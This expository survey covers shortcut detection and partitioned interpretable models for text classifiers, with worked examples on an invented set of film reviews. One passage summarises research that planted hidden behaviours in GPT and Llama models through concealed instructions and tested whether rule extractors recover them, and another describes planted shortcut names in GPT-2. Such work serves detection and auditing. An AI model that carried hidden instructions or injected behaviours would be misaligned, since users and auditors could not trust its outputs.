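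Rule learners that require a minimum coverage can miss rare shortcuts. With a penalty of 0.01 per rule, an optimal CORELS list cannot contain a rule that covers 0.3% of the data, however precise it is. Omitting the rule has little effect on training accuracy, but the shortcut may become more common in later data. For example, an actor whose name rarely appears in the training reviews may star in next year's most reviewed film.

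Eshuijs and colleagues also found that most of the effect in GPT-2 passed through a few of the last layers' attention heads, the components that move information between word positions. Switching these heads off reduced the average drop from 30 points to 6. A highlighting method built on them separated the planted names from random ones about as well as LIME did, and both did better than integrated gradients.

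### Planted tests of rule-based methods

Few studies have tested rule-based methods in this way. Zhang and colleagues tested DISCO, but they added phrases to at least 20% of the training texts, so their test provides little evidence about rare shortcuts like the actors' names.

Sovrano (2025), in *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?*, planted rules in five GPT and Llama models through hidden instructions, without training. Each model first scored thousands of topics on 11 properties, such as how common or controversial they are. A program then added an instruction whenever a topic's scores met a condition. For example, the model had to answer in one sentence unless the topic was very common. The rule extractors got only the topic scores and measurements of the answers, such as length and tone. They had to recover 14 pairs, each consisting of a planted condition and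 a measurement it affected.

Decision trees recovered none of the pairs exactly. RuleFit, which takes rules from many small trees and keeps the most useful, ranked an exact match first 31% of the time. Sovrano's method, RuleSHAP, which favours rules built on influential features, did so 57% of the time. Exact matching is strict, because a rule with slightly different conditions can select the same topics. The two methods were almost equal when the topics selected by the top rule were compared with those selected by the planted condition, with median correlations of 0.75 and 0.76. Sovrano did not report this measure for decision trees. RuleSHAP also produced between 943 and 2,316 rules per model, so an auditor would depend on its ranking.

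These models generated explanations rather than assigning labels. No study appears to have planted a shortcut in a text classifier and checked whether a rule list or a single decision tree recovers it. The protocol of Bastings and colleagues would need little change to test this. One would fit a rule list to the classifier's predictions and check whether the list contains the nonsense words in the right order.

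### How much should an edit change the prediction?

A counterfactual edit is a minimal change to a text that removes one feature without changing the correct label. If the classifier doesn't use that feature, and the edit changes nothing else it uses, the prediction should stay the same.

Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, derive how large the change should be for a classifier that exploits a correlation fully. They assume that the classifier has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly and that, among texts with the same label, the feature is unrelated to the rest of the text. Then, for a feature with value s,

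log-odds of the prediction = log-odds from the rest of the text + λ(s),

where λ(s) = ln( P(s | positive) / P(s | negative) ).

In the invented collection of 1,000 reviews, 38% of positive reviews and 2% of negative ones have a high score, so λ is ln(0.38/0.02) = 2.94 for reviews with a high score and ln(0.62/0.98) = −0.46 for those without one. Deleting a high score should therefore lower the log-odds by 3.40, the logarithm of the odds ratio of 30. A smaller shift would mean that the classifier uses the correlation only partly.

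The same shift in log-odds can be a large or a tiny change in probability, depending on the prose:

| Probability of "positive" from the prose alone | With a high score | Without it | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 39% | 56 points |
| 99% | 99.95% | 98.4% | 1.5 points |

An experiment that averages changes in probability over clear-cut reviews can miss a strong shortcut. The shortcut is easier to detect in ambiguous texts or in texts where the feature contradicts the label.

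### How UNMASK finds features to test

An edit test requires a suspected shortcut, and UNMASK, a system built by Ravuru and Srivastava, automates the search for one. It prompts GPT-4o with 5,000 training texts, in small batches and without their labels, to find surface patterns that recur but that the task does not logically require. GPT-4o writes each pattern as a line of code that tests whether a condition is true or false of any text. For example, one condition for sentence pairs is true if the second sentence is more than 1.5 times as long as the first. A program can then run the condition on the whole dataset and get the same results every time.

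For MNLI, GPT-4o proposed 625 conditions, which UNMASK reduced to ten:

1. It removed duplicates, leaving 395.
2. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checked whether each condition matched its description. GPT-4o rewrote faulty ones, and 301 survived.
3. UNMASK merged conditions that had similar descriptions and covered mostly the same texts, leaving 172.
4. On 70% of the texts, it tested whether each condition was associated with each label, and kept associations that were statistically significant with an odds ratio of at least 1.5.
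5. It repeated the test on the other 30% and dropped associations that did not hold up.
6. It removed conditions with very high coverage or very low precision, kept one from each group that tended to occur together, and ranked the rest by an equal mix of odds ratio, coverage and precision.

Steps 4 and 5 guard against chance associations. With 172 conditions and three labels, there are 516 possible associations, and about 26 would look significant at the usual 5% threshold even if none were real. UNMASK applies a correction that limits the expected share of false discoveries among its findings to 5%. A chance association in the first part of the data is also unlikely to recur in the second.

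### How UNMASK tests a classifier

The ten conditions describe the dataset, as in an audit without a black box. UNMASK next screens the trained classifier on texts where the feature is present but points to the wrong label. In the invented collection, these are the ten negative reviews with a high score, and the network labels six of them positive. If it also mislabels 20 of the 490 negative reviews without a score, the error rates are 60% and about 4%. A gap that large easily passes the screen, but it could have another cause. Reviewers who give a high score may write milder prose even when the review is negative.

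UNMASK therefore uses GPT-4o to make small edits to the texts that remove the feature. GPT-4o is not allowed to simply substitute a synonym. A program confirms that the feature is gone, and Qwen3-32B then labels the edited text without being given the original label. If the two labels differ, GPT-4o gets feedback and tries again.

One MNLI pair is about Nepalese temples. Its second sentence used the words "neither" and "no one" to deny that temples of either religion could be pagodas, on the grounds that the style was unfamiliar there. GPT-4o reworded this with "cannot" and "unknown" instead, and deleted "all" from the first sentence. The two sentences still contradict each other, but four of the ten conditions no longer apply.

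For each pair of texts, UNMASK measures how much the edit changes the classifier's probability for the associated label. It counts the feature as confirmed if the average drop is more than 3 points and a paired t-test gives a p-value below 0.01. Comparing each text with its own edited version controls for differences in difficulty between texts.

### What UNMASK confirmed

Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI three times each, and each model's results were the same in all three runs. BERT relied on nine of the ten features and RoBERTa on six. The table gives the average drop and the number of original texts with an accepted edit.

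| Feature of the sentence pair | Label | Odds ratio | Texts | Drop (points) | Confirmed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Entailment | 3.49 | 106 | 15.0 | Both |
| Shared words exceed half of the shorter sentence | Entailment | 3.18 | 188 | 13.2 | Both |
| Shared words exceed 40% of all distinct words | Entailment | 3.08 | 141 | 11.4 | Both |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long | Neutral | 3.26 | 93 | 11.1 | Both |
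| "Never", "nothing" or similar in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | 152 | 8.6 | Both |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | 7.9 | Both |
| Absolute words in both sentences, negative in only one | Contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | 10.1 | BERT |
| "There", "is" or similar, then "no" or "none" | Contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | 6.8 | BERT |
| "And", "but" or "however", then "never" or "always" | Contradiction | 3.35 | 75 | 6.7 | BERT |
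| "Always", "all" or "every", then "never", "none" or "no" | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | 7.4 | Neither |

Word overlap produced the three largest drops, although its odds ratios were among the lowest.

The feature with an odds ratio of 10 failed the significance test on both networks, even though its average drop of 7.4 points was larger than those of two features that passed. It failed because only 27 texts were available, and with so few, the test had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of the size observed. The result therefore doesn't show whether the networks rely on the feature.

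More generally, imperfect edits can make a classifier seem to rely on a shortcut when it doesn't. A graduate-level annotator checked 100 accepted edits, half from MNLI and half from CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not. The edits had removed the feature in 98 cases and preserved the correct label in 94. Five of the six label changes were in MNLI, where 10% of the edits had shifted the label, for instance by softening "never" to "rarely". A good classifier should respond to such changes. If each one lowered the probability of the old label by 70 points, the average would fall by 7 points without any shortcut, about as much as it fell for several of the contradiction features.

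Ravuru and Srivastava used the same edits for BERT and RoBERTa. On the three features confirmed only for BERT, RoBERTa's average drop in probability was below 3 points. Faulty edits should have lowered RoBERTa's probabilities too, so BERT probably does rely on those three features. For word overlap, the drops are larger than faulty edits could easily explain.

On CivilComments, all ten features passed on both networks, with drops of 24 to 67 points. Six were mentions of race, religion or sexual orientation. The largest drop came from insults such as "idiot", which are a valid reason to call a comment toxic. The drops are upper limits for any one feature, because UNMASK removed all the listed features in a comment at once. When it removed only one at a time, every feature except interjections still passed on BERT.

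For film reviews, UNMASK selected ten features from SST-2 and ten from IMDB. Five of the SST-2 features and eight of the IMDB features occurred often enough to test on BERT, and none was confirmed. The average change was 0.3 points for SST-2 and 0.7 for IMDB. All the features were ordinary words of praise or criticism, such as "superb" and "terrible", and the edited reviews still expressed the same opinion in other ways. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this result, since such words are part of what the task measures. Near-certain predictions could also have hidden some reliance on these words, as in the 99% row above.

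The result does not clear sentiment classifiers of shortcuts in general. Numeric scores, which BERT sometimes relies on, were not among the features tested.

### Using the conditions to repair a classifier

The same conditions can sort the training texts into groups, such as contradictions with and without a negation. Ravuru and Srivastava balanced these groups and tried several repairs. One retrains only the network's last layer on the balanced texts. Another, product of experts, trains the network alongside a small model that receives only the shortcut features. Training multiplies the two models' probabilities, so the network gains little by learning patterns the small model already captures. A weighted version gives more weight to rare combinations of feature and label. A fourth method, LEACE, erases the features from the network's internal representation.

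They measured ordinary accuracy on MNLI and robustness on HANS, whose sentence pairs share most of their words. In half of the HANS pairs, the first sentence does not entail the second, as with "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge". For CivilComments, they reported worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of identity group and label where the classifier did worst. The table shows the results for BERT, in per cent.

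| Training method | MNLI | HANS | CivilComments, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.6 | 52.4 | 59.0 |
| Product of experts | 83.7 | 63.8 | 66.0 |
| Weighted product of experts | at least 83.4 | 65.0 | 64.7 |
| Last layer retrained | 81.2 | no gain | 71.8 |
| LEACE | about 70 | 57.3 | 65.4 |

The weighted product of experts raised accuracy on HANS by 12.6 points and lowered it on MNLI by about one point. Much of the reliance on the shortcut remained, though. BERT's accuracy rose from 1% to only 19% on pairs where one sentence was a contiguous piece of the other but did not follow from it. RoBERTa started higher on HANS, at 74.5%, and gained 4 points.

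Retraining the last layer was the best repair on CivilComments. It lowered average accuracy by 1.6 points, and its worst-group accuracy slightly exceeded the 70.1% that earlier researchers had reached with hand-labelled groups. On MNLI, it was one of the worst repairs and lowered BERT's worst-group accuracy from 62% to 38%. LEACE lost about 15 points on MNLI. When Ravuru and Srivastava applied LEACE to the unconfirmed sentiment features in IMDB, accuracy fell from 92% to 72%, because the task needs the words of praise and criticism that were erased.

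It is less clear how much the edit test contributed to these repairs. Dropping the one CivilComments feature that failed the test on its own raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 70.7% to 71.8%, but repeated training runs differed by more than that. The choice of features helped in some cases. With the last layer retrained, conditions based on single-word statistics reached 68.2% after the same filtering. But with a product of experts, unfiltered single words reached 69.3%, against 66.0% for UNMASK's conditions.

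Ravuru and Srivastava did not train on the edited texts themselves. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) explains one danger of such training when the edits change the correct label. If the editors alter only some of the features that determine the label, the model can learn to depend on those and neglect the others. It may then do worse than a model trained only on unedited texts.

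### Hidden side effects and larger models

UNMASK can test only for shortcuts that can be written as a line of code. A condition can check for the word "never" or count shared words, but it can't detect sarcasm, identify a review's topic or determine whether its style resembles that of a particular website. A classifier that passed every test could still rely on any of these features.

Edits also change more than their target. Rewriting a sentence to remove "no one" can make it shorter or more formal, and the classifier may respond to that. *RATE* (2024), a method for studying models that score the quality of answers, rewrites each text once to remove the feature and again to put it back. It then compares the two rewrites, which cancels the side effects they share. UNMASK compares edits with originals, so it does not cancel these side effects.

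BERT and RoBERTa are also small by the standards of 2026, with little more than 100 million parameters each in the versions tested. Matton and colleagues tested six language models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters on two tasks. In one, the models classified solutions to maths problems as correct or incorrect, and the shortcut was a final sentence such as "I think this solution is correct". In the other, they classified biographies as describing an attorney or a paralegal, and the shortcut was the person's gender. One value of the shortcut appeared in 95% of the training texts with one label and 5% of those with the other.

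The researchers then reversed the association in the test texts. Averaged over the six models, the AUC fell to between 0.06 and 0.38, depending on the task and training method, which is worse than guessing. Training on balanced data gave AUCs between 0.69 and 0.95. The models already used the maths shortcut before any fine-tuning. Their average AUC on the reversed texts was then 0.11, because they tended to agree with whatever opinion the text stated.

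Matton and colleagues used counterfactual edits to correct for the shortcut as well as to test for it. They made a version of each text for every value of the shortcut and averaged the predictions across versions, which raised the AUC of the fine-tuned models to between 0.68 and 0.95. This needs no retraining, but someone has to know the shortcut and all its possible values in advance.

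## How do partitioned models share the work between rules and a black box?

An ordinary rule list ends with a default label for the texts that no rule covers. A partitioned model instead defers those texts to a black box, which means that it passes them on and adopts the black box's labels. For the invented collection of 1,000 film reviews, a partitioned model might be:

1. If the review contains a high score, label it positive.
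2. Otherwise, if it contains a praise word, label it positive.
3. Otherwise, defer to the neural network.

The two rules label 450 reviews and get 30 of them wrong. If the network has a 6% error rate on the other 550, it gets 33 wrong, so the whole model makes 63 errors and has an error rate of 6.3%.

Suppose the network alone would make 52 errors: 6 on the high-score reviews, 13 on the other reviews with a praise word, and 33 on the rest. The table shows what happens as the rules are used to classify more of the reviews.

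| Lines that replace the network | Coverage | Errors by rules | Errors by network | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | 52 | 94.8% |
| Score rule | 20% | 10 | 46 | 94.4% |
| Score and praise rules | 45% | 30 | 33 | 93.7% |
| Both rules and the default "negative" | 100% | 110 | 0 | 89.0% |

The accuracy cost of a partitioned model is the black box's accuracy minus its own, which is 1.1 points for the model with two rules. The deferred texts don't contribute to it, because they get the black box's label either way. The cost is therefore

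coverage × (error rate of the rules − error rate of the black box),

with both error rates measured on the covered texts. In the example, this is 0.45 × (6.7% − 4.2%) = 1.1 points. If the rules are right more often than the black box on the texts they cover, the cost is negative.

### Sufficient explanations

The rules in a partitioned model assign labels directly, so they can explain those labels exactly. Frost, Lipton and colleagues (2024), in *Partially Interpretable Models with Guarantees on Coverage and Accuracy*, call an explanation sufficient if every input that meets it gets the same label. Anchors lack this property because they allow exceptions. With such an explanation, a bank might tell an applicant that it refused a loan because their salary was 15,000, and then lend to someone who earns 10,000.

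In an ordered list, it is enough to explain a decision by giving the condition that applied and noting that no earlier one did. The explanation is simpler when all the rules give the same label. In the film-review model, for example, any review with a praise word is positive whether or not it has a score. Frost and colleagues suggest using such single-label lists where only unfavourable decisions need an explanation.

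Sufficiency also makes the effect of an edit easy to predict. Adding "9/10" to any review makes the film-review model label it positive, and a reader can see this from the first line without running an experiment.

Some ways of dividing the work remove sufficiency. Suppose a separate program, called a gate, selects the reviews that are easy enough for the rules. It might send one review containing "superb" to the rules, which label it positive, and another to the network, which labels it negative. The word "superb" then doesn't guarantee a label. Unordered rules have a similar problem if a separate function settles conflicts between them, because a rule that explains one text's label may also apply to a text with the opposite label. The film-review model avoids both problems because it tries its rules in order, and their conditions determine which texts go to the network.

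### Earlier hybrids

Wang and Lin (2019), in *Hybrid Predictive Model*, use a set of positive rules and a set of negative ones. An input that meets any positive rule is positive. Otherwise, if it meets any negative rule, it is negative, and if it meets neither kind, the model defers. Wang and Lin look for the rules that minimise

error rate + α₁ × (number of conditions) − α₂ × coverage.

The weight α₁ penalizes a longer model, and α₂ rewards a larger covered region. In the film-review example, adding the praise rule raises coverage by 0.25 and the error rate by 0.007. With α₂ = 0.05, the reward for the extra coverage is 0.0125, which exceeds the added error by 0.0055, so the rule is worth adding if α₁ is below 0.0055.

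The search repeatedly adds or removes a rule and sometimes accepts a change that makes the model worse. It needs the black box's predictions but not access to its internals. On census data, two rules decided 71.6% of cases, and the combined model was 85.0% accurate, compared with 85.6% for the black box alone. On a survey about juvenile delinquency, two rules decided 80% of cases with no loss of accuracy. On two other datasets, accuracy fell steadily as the rules decided more cases.

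Pan, Wang and Hara (2020), in *Interpretable Companions for Black-Box Models*, let the user choose between a rule and the black box for each input. Their rules come in order of decreasing accuracy, so a user who wants more coverage goes further down the list. Since nobody knows in advance how far a user will go, they train the list to do well at every stopping point. If A₀ is the black box's accuracy, and Aₘ and Tₘ are the accuracy and coverage of the model that uses the first m rules, they maximise the area under the curve that connects these points,

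½ Σ (Aₘ + Aₘ₋₁)(Tₘ − Tₘ₋₁),

minus a penalty for each rule. The film-review table gives an area of 0.927, compared with 0.948 if the rules matched the network's accuracy throughout.

With random forests as the black box, this method had a larger area on seven of eight tabular datasets than two rule learners that did not use the black box. It never beat the better of the two by more than 0.011. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes the companion rules as an approximation of the black box, but Pan and colleagues stress that the rules are not meant to explain it. The rules compete with the black box and replace it where they perform well enough.

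Pan and colleagues also asked 154 people, mostly students, to choose between a rule and a more accurate black box. About 80% accepted a rule with a relative accuracy loss of up to 4%. At a loss of 5%, the share fell by about 20 points, but at least 30% still preferred the rule at a loss of 25%. If each user can choose, however, two people who satisfy the same rule can get different labels, so the rule is no longer a sufficient explanation.

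In *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023) point out that random searches make it hard to reach a chosen coverage. Their method, HybridCORELS, extends the branch-and-bound search of CORELS. The user sets a minimum coverage, and if the search finishes, it proves that no other rule list built from the same candidates does better on the training objective.

HybridCORELS comes in two versions. One fits the rules to complement a black box that is already trained. The other fits the rules first, then trains a black box with emphasis on the inputs the rules don't cover. The black box's errors can't be measured yet when this second version fits the rules, so it assumes that the black box will err only where examples with identical features have different labels.

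Ferry and colleagues also derive a general bound on the error of hybrid models. The bound is tightest at an intermediate level of coverage. That level falls as the black box gets more complex and rises with the amount of data. They warn that the bound is too loose to use for choosing coverage.

Frost and colleagues list this work among those without sufficiency, probably because its general definition allows any gate. But HybridCORELS uses the rules' conditions to determine which inputs to defer, so its explanations do seem sufficient.

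### A greedy algorithm with a guarantee

Frost and colleagues wanted a fast algorithm with separate guarantees for length, coverage and errors. The user supplies a set of candidate rules, a minimum share of the training examples that each rule must newly cover, and a target for total coverage. Like Rivest's algorithm, this one builds the list from the top and removes the examples that each new rule covers. At each step, it considers the rules that cover enough of the remaining examples and adds the one with the lowest error rate on those examples. Once the list reaches the target coverage, the algorithm adds a last line that defers to the black box.

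Suppose each candidate rule for the film reviews has one condition, every rule must cover at least 100 new reviews, and the target is 45%. The score rule comes first because it is more precise than the praise rule. The praise rule comes second because it covers 250 of the remaining reviews with an error rate of 8%, still the lowest available. The result is the three-line model above.

If each rule had to cover at least 250 new reviews and the target were 30%, the algorithm would take the praise rule and stop. The score rule covers only 200 reviews, so it could not enter the list.

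The guarantee compares the result with any other partitioned list, including the best one. Suppose that list has k rules, covers a share c of the training examples and mislabels a share b of those it covers. With suitable settings, the algorithm finds a list with

- at most 4k rules,
- coverage of at least c/2, and
- an error rate of at most 4b on the examples it covers.

The film-review list has k = 2, c = 45% and b = 6.7%, so the guarantee is at most eight rules, coverage of at least 22.5% and an error rate of at most 26.7%. An error rate that high would make the rules useless compared with a network that is wrong about 5% of the time. One of the other settings lowers the limit on the error rate to 1.25b, or 8.3%, but guarantees coverage of only 4.5%.

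### Why the guarantee holds

The proof shows that a good enough rule is always available until the algorithm reaches its target. For the guarantee above, that target is c/2, and each rule must newly cover at least c/(4k) of all examples.

1. Rewrite the comparison list so that its rules don't overlap. The praise rule, for example, becomes "praise word and no high score". The errors of the separate rules then add up to the errors of the list.
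2. Before the algorithm reaches its target, it has covered less than c/2. At least half of the examples that the comparison list covers must therefore remain.
3. Set aside any comparison rules that now cover too few of the remaining examples to qualify. There are at most k of them, and each covers less than c/(4k), so together they account for less than a quarter of the comparison list's examples. The other comparison rules still cover at least a quarter.
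4. Even if those rules make all of the comparison list's errors, their combined error rate is at most 4b. At least one of them must have an error rate no higher than that.
5. The algorithm takes the qualifying rule with the lowest error rate, so every rule it adds has an error rate of at most 4b on the examples it newly covers. The same limit applies to the whole list.

Each new rule covers at least c/(4k) of the examples, so the algorithm covers c/2 of them after at most 2k rules, which is half the stated limit of 4k.

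The first step is hard to carry out in practice. The algorithm has to consider conditions that combine up to k simpler ones, and their number grows very quickly with k. Its settings also depend on c and k, which nobody knows before finding the comparison list. In their experiments, Frost and colleagues instead allowed up to three conditions per rule and chose the settings by cross-validation. The theorem covers only the training examples, so an error bound for new texts needs a separate argument.

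### Results on 13 datasets

Frost and colleagues tested the algorithm on 13 tabular datasets. For each one, the black box was the best of a neural network, boosted trees, a support vector machine and a decision tree. On average, the partitioned lists covered 68.6% of test examples and lost 0.2 percentage points of accuracy. The table shows five of the datasets.

| Task | Black box accuracy | Partitioned accuracy | Coverage | Rules |
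|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | .821 | .819 | 12.4% | 1 |
| Car evaluation | .998 | .998 | 54.1% | 2 |
| Income | .840 | .835 | 89.6% | 21 |
| Spam email | .956 | .944 | 90.6% | 20 |
| Reoffending | .668 | .666 | 99.9% | 15 |

The losses are small partly because Frost and colleagues added rules only as long as the error on validation data stayed within 0.005 of the black box's. Coverage is more informative, since it measures the share of cases the rules could handle within that limit. It ranged from an eighth of the heart patients to nearly everyone in the reoffending data.

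Spam had the largest loss in accuracy, more than twice the limit. The loss comes only from emails the rules cover, so the rules' error rate on those emails must have been about 1.3 points higher than the black box's. Twenty rules is at the upper end of what the engineers interviewed by Heider and colleagues thought people could study.

The algorithm chooses rules without using the black box. It would select a rule with a 5% error rate where the black box is perfect over one with a 6% error rate where the black box does no better, even though using the second rule wouldn't reduce accuracy. This matters only if the black box's error rate varies a lot between regions.

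### Trees that defer

Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026), in *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*, build partitioned models from trees. Each leaf either gives a label or defers, so a reader can follow the path to find out which. Deferring has a price, λ, for each example. A leaf defers if

black box's error rate in the leaf + λ < error rate of the leaf's majority label.

A tree that tests for a high score and then for a praise word has three leaves:

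| Leaf | Error rate of its majority label | Network's error rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 5.0% | 3.0% | 2.0 points |
| Praise word, no high score | 8.0% | 5.2% | 2.8 points |
| Neither | 14.5% | 6.0% | 8.5 points |

At λ = 0.05, only the last leaf defers, which gives the same model as the list above. At λ = 0.025, the praise leaf defers too, and at λ = 0.01, every leaf does.

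Schwartz and colleagues propose three ways to build such trees:

- PI-Branches searches for the tree with the lowest total of errors, deferral costs and a penalty for each leaf. Without a limit on depth, it can prove that its tree is the best on the training data, but it may run out of memory.
- CART-and-convert grows an ordinary tree with CART, a standard greedy algorithm, and then applies the deferral test to each leaf. The black box has no influence on the shape of the tree.
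- PI-CART also grows the tree greedily, but it takes the option to defer into account at every split. It favours splits that separate regions where the black box distinguishes the labels well from regions where it does not.

They intended CART-and-convert as a simple baseline, but it did about as well as the other methods. They excluded three artificial datasets on which greedy algorithms are known to fail and two on which PI-Branches ran out of memory. On the remaining 15 datasets, they measured accuracy across all levels of coverage, and the methods' average scores were within 0.60 points of each other. Gaps reached 10.9 points on some small datasets but did not consistently favour any method.

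A theorem explains part of this result. Let R be the error rate of the ordinary tree when it never defers, and R* that of the best tree that never defers. If the conversion picks the best leaves to defer, and the black box is equally accurate in every region, then at any limit on deferral the converted tree's error rate exceeds the lowest achievable one by at most

R(1 − 2R*).

This limit covers convex combinations of models, formed by choosing between the models at random. If the ordinary tree is the best of its kind, the expression is at most 1/8, or 12.5 percentage points. Further terms allow for an imperfect conversion and for a black box whose accuracy varies.

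A converted tree can always do at least as well as one that never defers to the black box or one that always does. A tree that defers in only some leaves gains a limited amount by deferring, because the majority label is already right at least half the time in every leaf.

The bound is much looser than the gaps measured in the experiments. If the best tree has an error rate of 11%, the theorem allows a gap of 8.6 points. The gap could not exceed 11 points in any case, since the converted tree need not defer at all. The theorem therefore limits how much a cleverer method can gain, but it doesn't explain why the average difference was below one point.

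Schwartz and colleagues also created data in which the black box was perfect on one half and guessed at random on the other. One feature showed which half an example belonged to but was unrelated to the correct label. Splitting on it would not have helped CART predict the label, but PI-CART and PI-Branches could use it to defer to the black box in the half where it was perfect, and they clearly outperformed CART-and-convert. Something similar could happen with a network that classified English reviews well and French ones badly, if language was unrelated to sentiment.

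### Lists compared with trees

Frost and colleagues compared their lists with trees that deferred in their least accurate leaves. The lists did better on seven of the 13 datasets and the trees on four. On the spam data, the trees were slightly more accurate but covered only 3.2% of emails, compared with 90.6% for the lists. The comparison used one model of each kind per dataset, and the two models often had very different coverage.

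Schwartz and colleagues repeated the comparison at matched coverage, with 10 random splits of each dataset, and found no evidence that either kind of model is better. The trees were ahead by 0.61 to 0.96 points on average, but only because of the small datasets, where the results were noisy. On the four datasets with more than 10,000 examples, no difference exceeded about 0.4 points.

The features made much more difference. In the comparison of the three tree methods, each numerical feature of the spam data was reduced to whether it was above its median. CART-and-convert was 83.0% accurate at about 80% coverage, while the black box was 94.7% accurate. The lists of Frost and colleagues could use other thresholds and were 94.4% accurate at 91% coverage. Differences in pruning may explain part of the gap, but when trees also had the original numbers, they came within 1.5 points of the lists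 at every level of coverage. For text, the choice between "contains this word" and "contains this word at least three times" may matter more than the choice between a list and a tree.

Rules can also use features that a network supplies. In another experiment, Schwartz and colleagues used a tree to identify 200 species of bird from 112 visual properties, such as a black bill, which one network estimated from photographs. The tree classified 57% of the images itself and passed the rest to a second network that worked directly from the pixels. The combined system matched the accuracy of an established model whose final step was a neural network. The tree's explanations depended on the estimated properties, so a path could describe a bird incorrectly and still lead to the right species. A text classifier would have the same weakness if its rules relied on a network to detect sarcasm, because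 the rules would not show any shortcut the network used.

### Unequal access to the rules

Average coverage can hide large differences between groups of people. Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) measure these differences in *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* with the interpretability coverage disparity, which is the rules' coverage of the group they cover most minus their coverage of the group they cover least. They studied the methods of Wang and Lin and of Pan and colleagues, and both versions of HybridCORELS, on data about reoffending, income and employment. For each method, they trained about 10,000 models on resampled data and kept those that were nearly as accurate as a reference model.

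The disparity was largest when the rules covered between 25% and 75% of people. In some cases it was close to its maximum of 1, meaning that one group got almost only rule-based decisions and another almost only black-box ones. In the reoffending data, the rules in Wang and Lin's method generally covered African-American defendants less often than others. Individual treatment could also be arbitrary, since similarly accurate models often differed in whether they sent a given person's case to the rules or to the black box.

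Jabbar Zare and colleagues then made HybridCORELS reject any list with a disparity above 0.05 on the training data. This greatly reduced the disparity on test data, with little effect on accuracy or the number of rules. It did not make the treatment of individuals less arbitrary.

The same measure could help someone auditing texts. Suppose all 200 high-score reviews come from a website that contributed 250 reviews, and its other 50 contain no praise words. The rules cover 80% of that website's reviews and 33% of the 750 reviews from elsewhere, a disparity of 47 points. A gap like this would be a reason to check whether a rule depends on how one source formats its texts.

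### What the partition reveals about shortcuts

The covered region contains the texts for which a few simple features predict the labels about as well as the black box does. If the task is supposed to require understanding, each rule is worth inspecting as a possible shortcut. Frost's algorithm also puts the rules in a useful order, because a precise shortcut with enough coverage tends to enter the list early. As with DISCO, a person still has to decide which rules are a problem.

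A partitioned model can also increase reliance on a shortcut. The score rule mislabels all ten negative reviews that have a high score, while the network labels four of them correctly. An analyst who adds the rule to make the model easier to understand therefore loses those four correct labels.

Deleting the score rule doesn't necessarily remove the shortcut. Without it, the praise rule covers 370 reviews and makes 22 errors. The network handles the other 630, including 80 with a high score, and makes at most 39 errors. Coverage falls from 45% to 37%, and total errors fall from 63 to at most 61. The visible part of the model no longer uses scores, but the network may still rely on them for those 80 reviews.

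The part deferred to the black box therefore needs its own tests, such as counterfactual edits. Frost and colleagues required every rule to cover at least 1% of the training examples, so rare shortcuts, such as the actors' names that Eshuijs and colleagues planted, also end up in the deferred part.

### Tests on text

Nearly all this evidence comes from tabular data. Even the spam dataset represents each email as 57 numerical features rather than as text. Pan and colleagues leave text to future work.

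Wang and Lin ran two tests that used written reviews. The first used 25,901 Yelp reviews of doctors to predict whether a review had received at least one "useful" vote. The features were 2,315 word stems, and a rule could require a word to be present or absent. As the rules handled more of the reviews, accuracy fell slowly at first and then faster. The second test used critics' reviews to predict whether a film would earn at least 30% more than its budget. When the rules handled few films, the partitioned models slightly outperformed the black box alone, but the test set had only 124 films, so one extra correct prediction raises accuracy by 0.8 points.

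These tests provide little evidence about shortcuts in modern text classifiers. Wang and Lin removed all numbers and punctuation before training, so neither the rules nor the black box could have used a score such as "9/10". The black boxes were boosted trees and a small neural network, both using word counts, which omit word order. A pretrained network such as BERT uses word order and would probably make fewer errors. Replacing it with rules could therefore reduce accuracy more than these tests suggest, unless BERT also did no better than the rules on the texts the rules covered.

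## How can a confident region be certified, and what does the certificate leave out?

A network that outputs "positive, 99%" may be wrong far more often than one time in a hundred, since nothing in its training forces the percentage to match its accuracy. Researchers call a classifier calibrated if the two do match, so that 90% of the predictions it makes with 90% confidence are correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the mismatch:

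ECE = Σ (share of predictions in the bin) × | accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin |.

A low ECE can hide errors that cancel out. If a network is 90% confident about two equally common kinds of review, and gets all of one kind right but only 80% of the other, the calibration error for that bin is zero. The ECE is also an estimate from one sample, with no margin of error. Yao and colleagues' average black-box ranking can't bound the error rate either, because it uses no true labels.

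A certified region is a describable set of inputs on which the error rate has a proven upper bound that holds with a stated probability. Certifying a region requires correct labels and some classical statistics.

### Counting errors in a fixed region

The procedure has four steps:

1. Fix the classifier and the region, for example "reviews that contain a high score".
2. Draw n fresh texts at random from the region and have people label them.
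3. Count the classifier's errors, E.
4. Find the error rate u at which E or fewer errors would have a probability of exactly γ, such as 5%.

The last step means solving

Σ C(n, i) uⁱ (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = γ, summed from i = 0 to E,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i texts out of n. Clopper and Pearson published this bound in 1934, and Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, build on it. If the true error rate were above u, so few errors would turn up in less than 5% of samples. The procedure therefore gives a bound below the true rate at most 5% of the time, whatever the classifier and whatever the texts.

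With no errors, the equation reduces to (1 − u)ⁿ = γ, so u = 1 − γ^(1/n). If there are no errors in 300 texts, the error rate is at most 0.99% with 95% confidence. Suppose an analyst draws 200 fresh reviews with a high score from the invented film reviews, and the rule "high score: positive" gets 10 wrong while the neural network gets 6 wrong. At the same confidence level, the error rate is at most 8.3% for the rule and 5.8% for the network.

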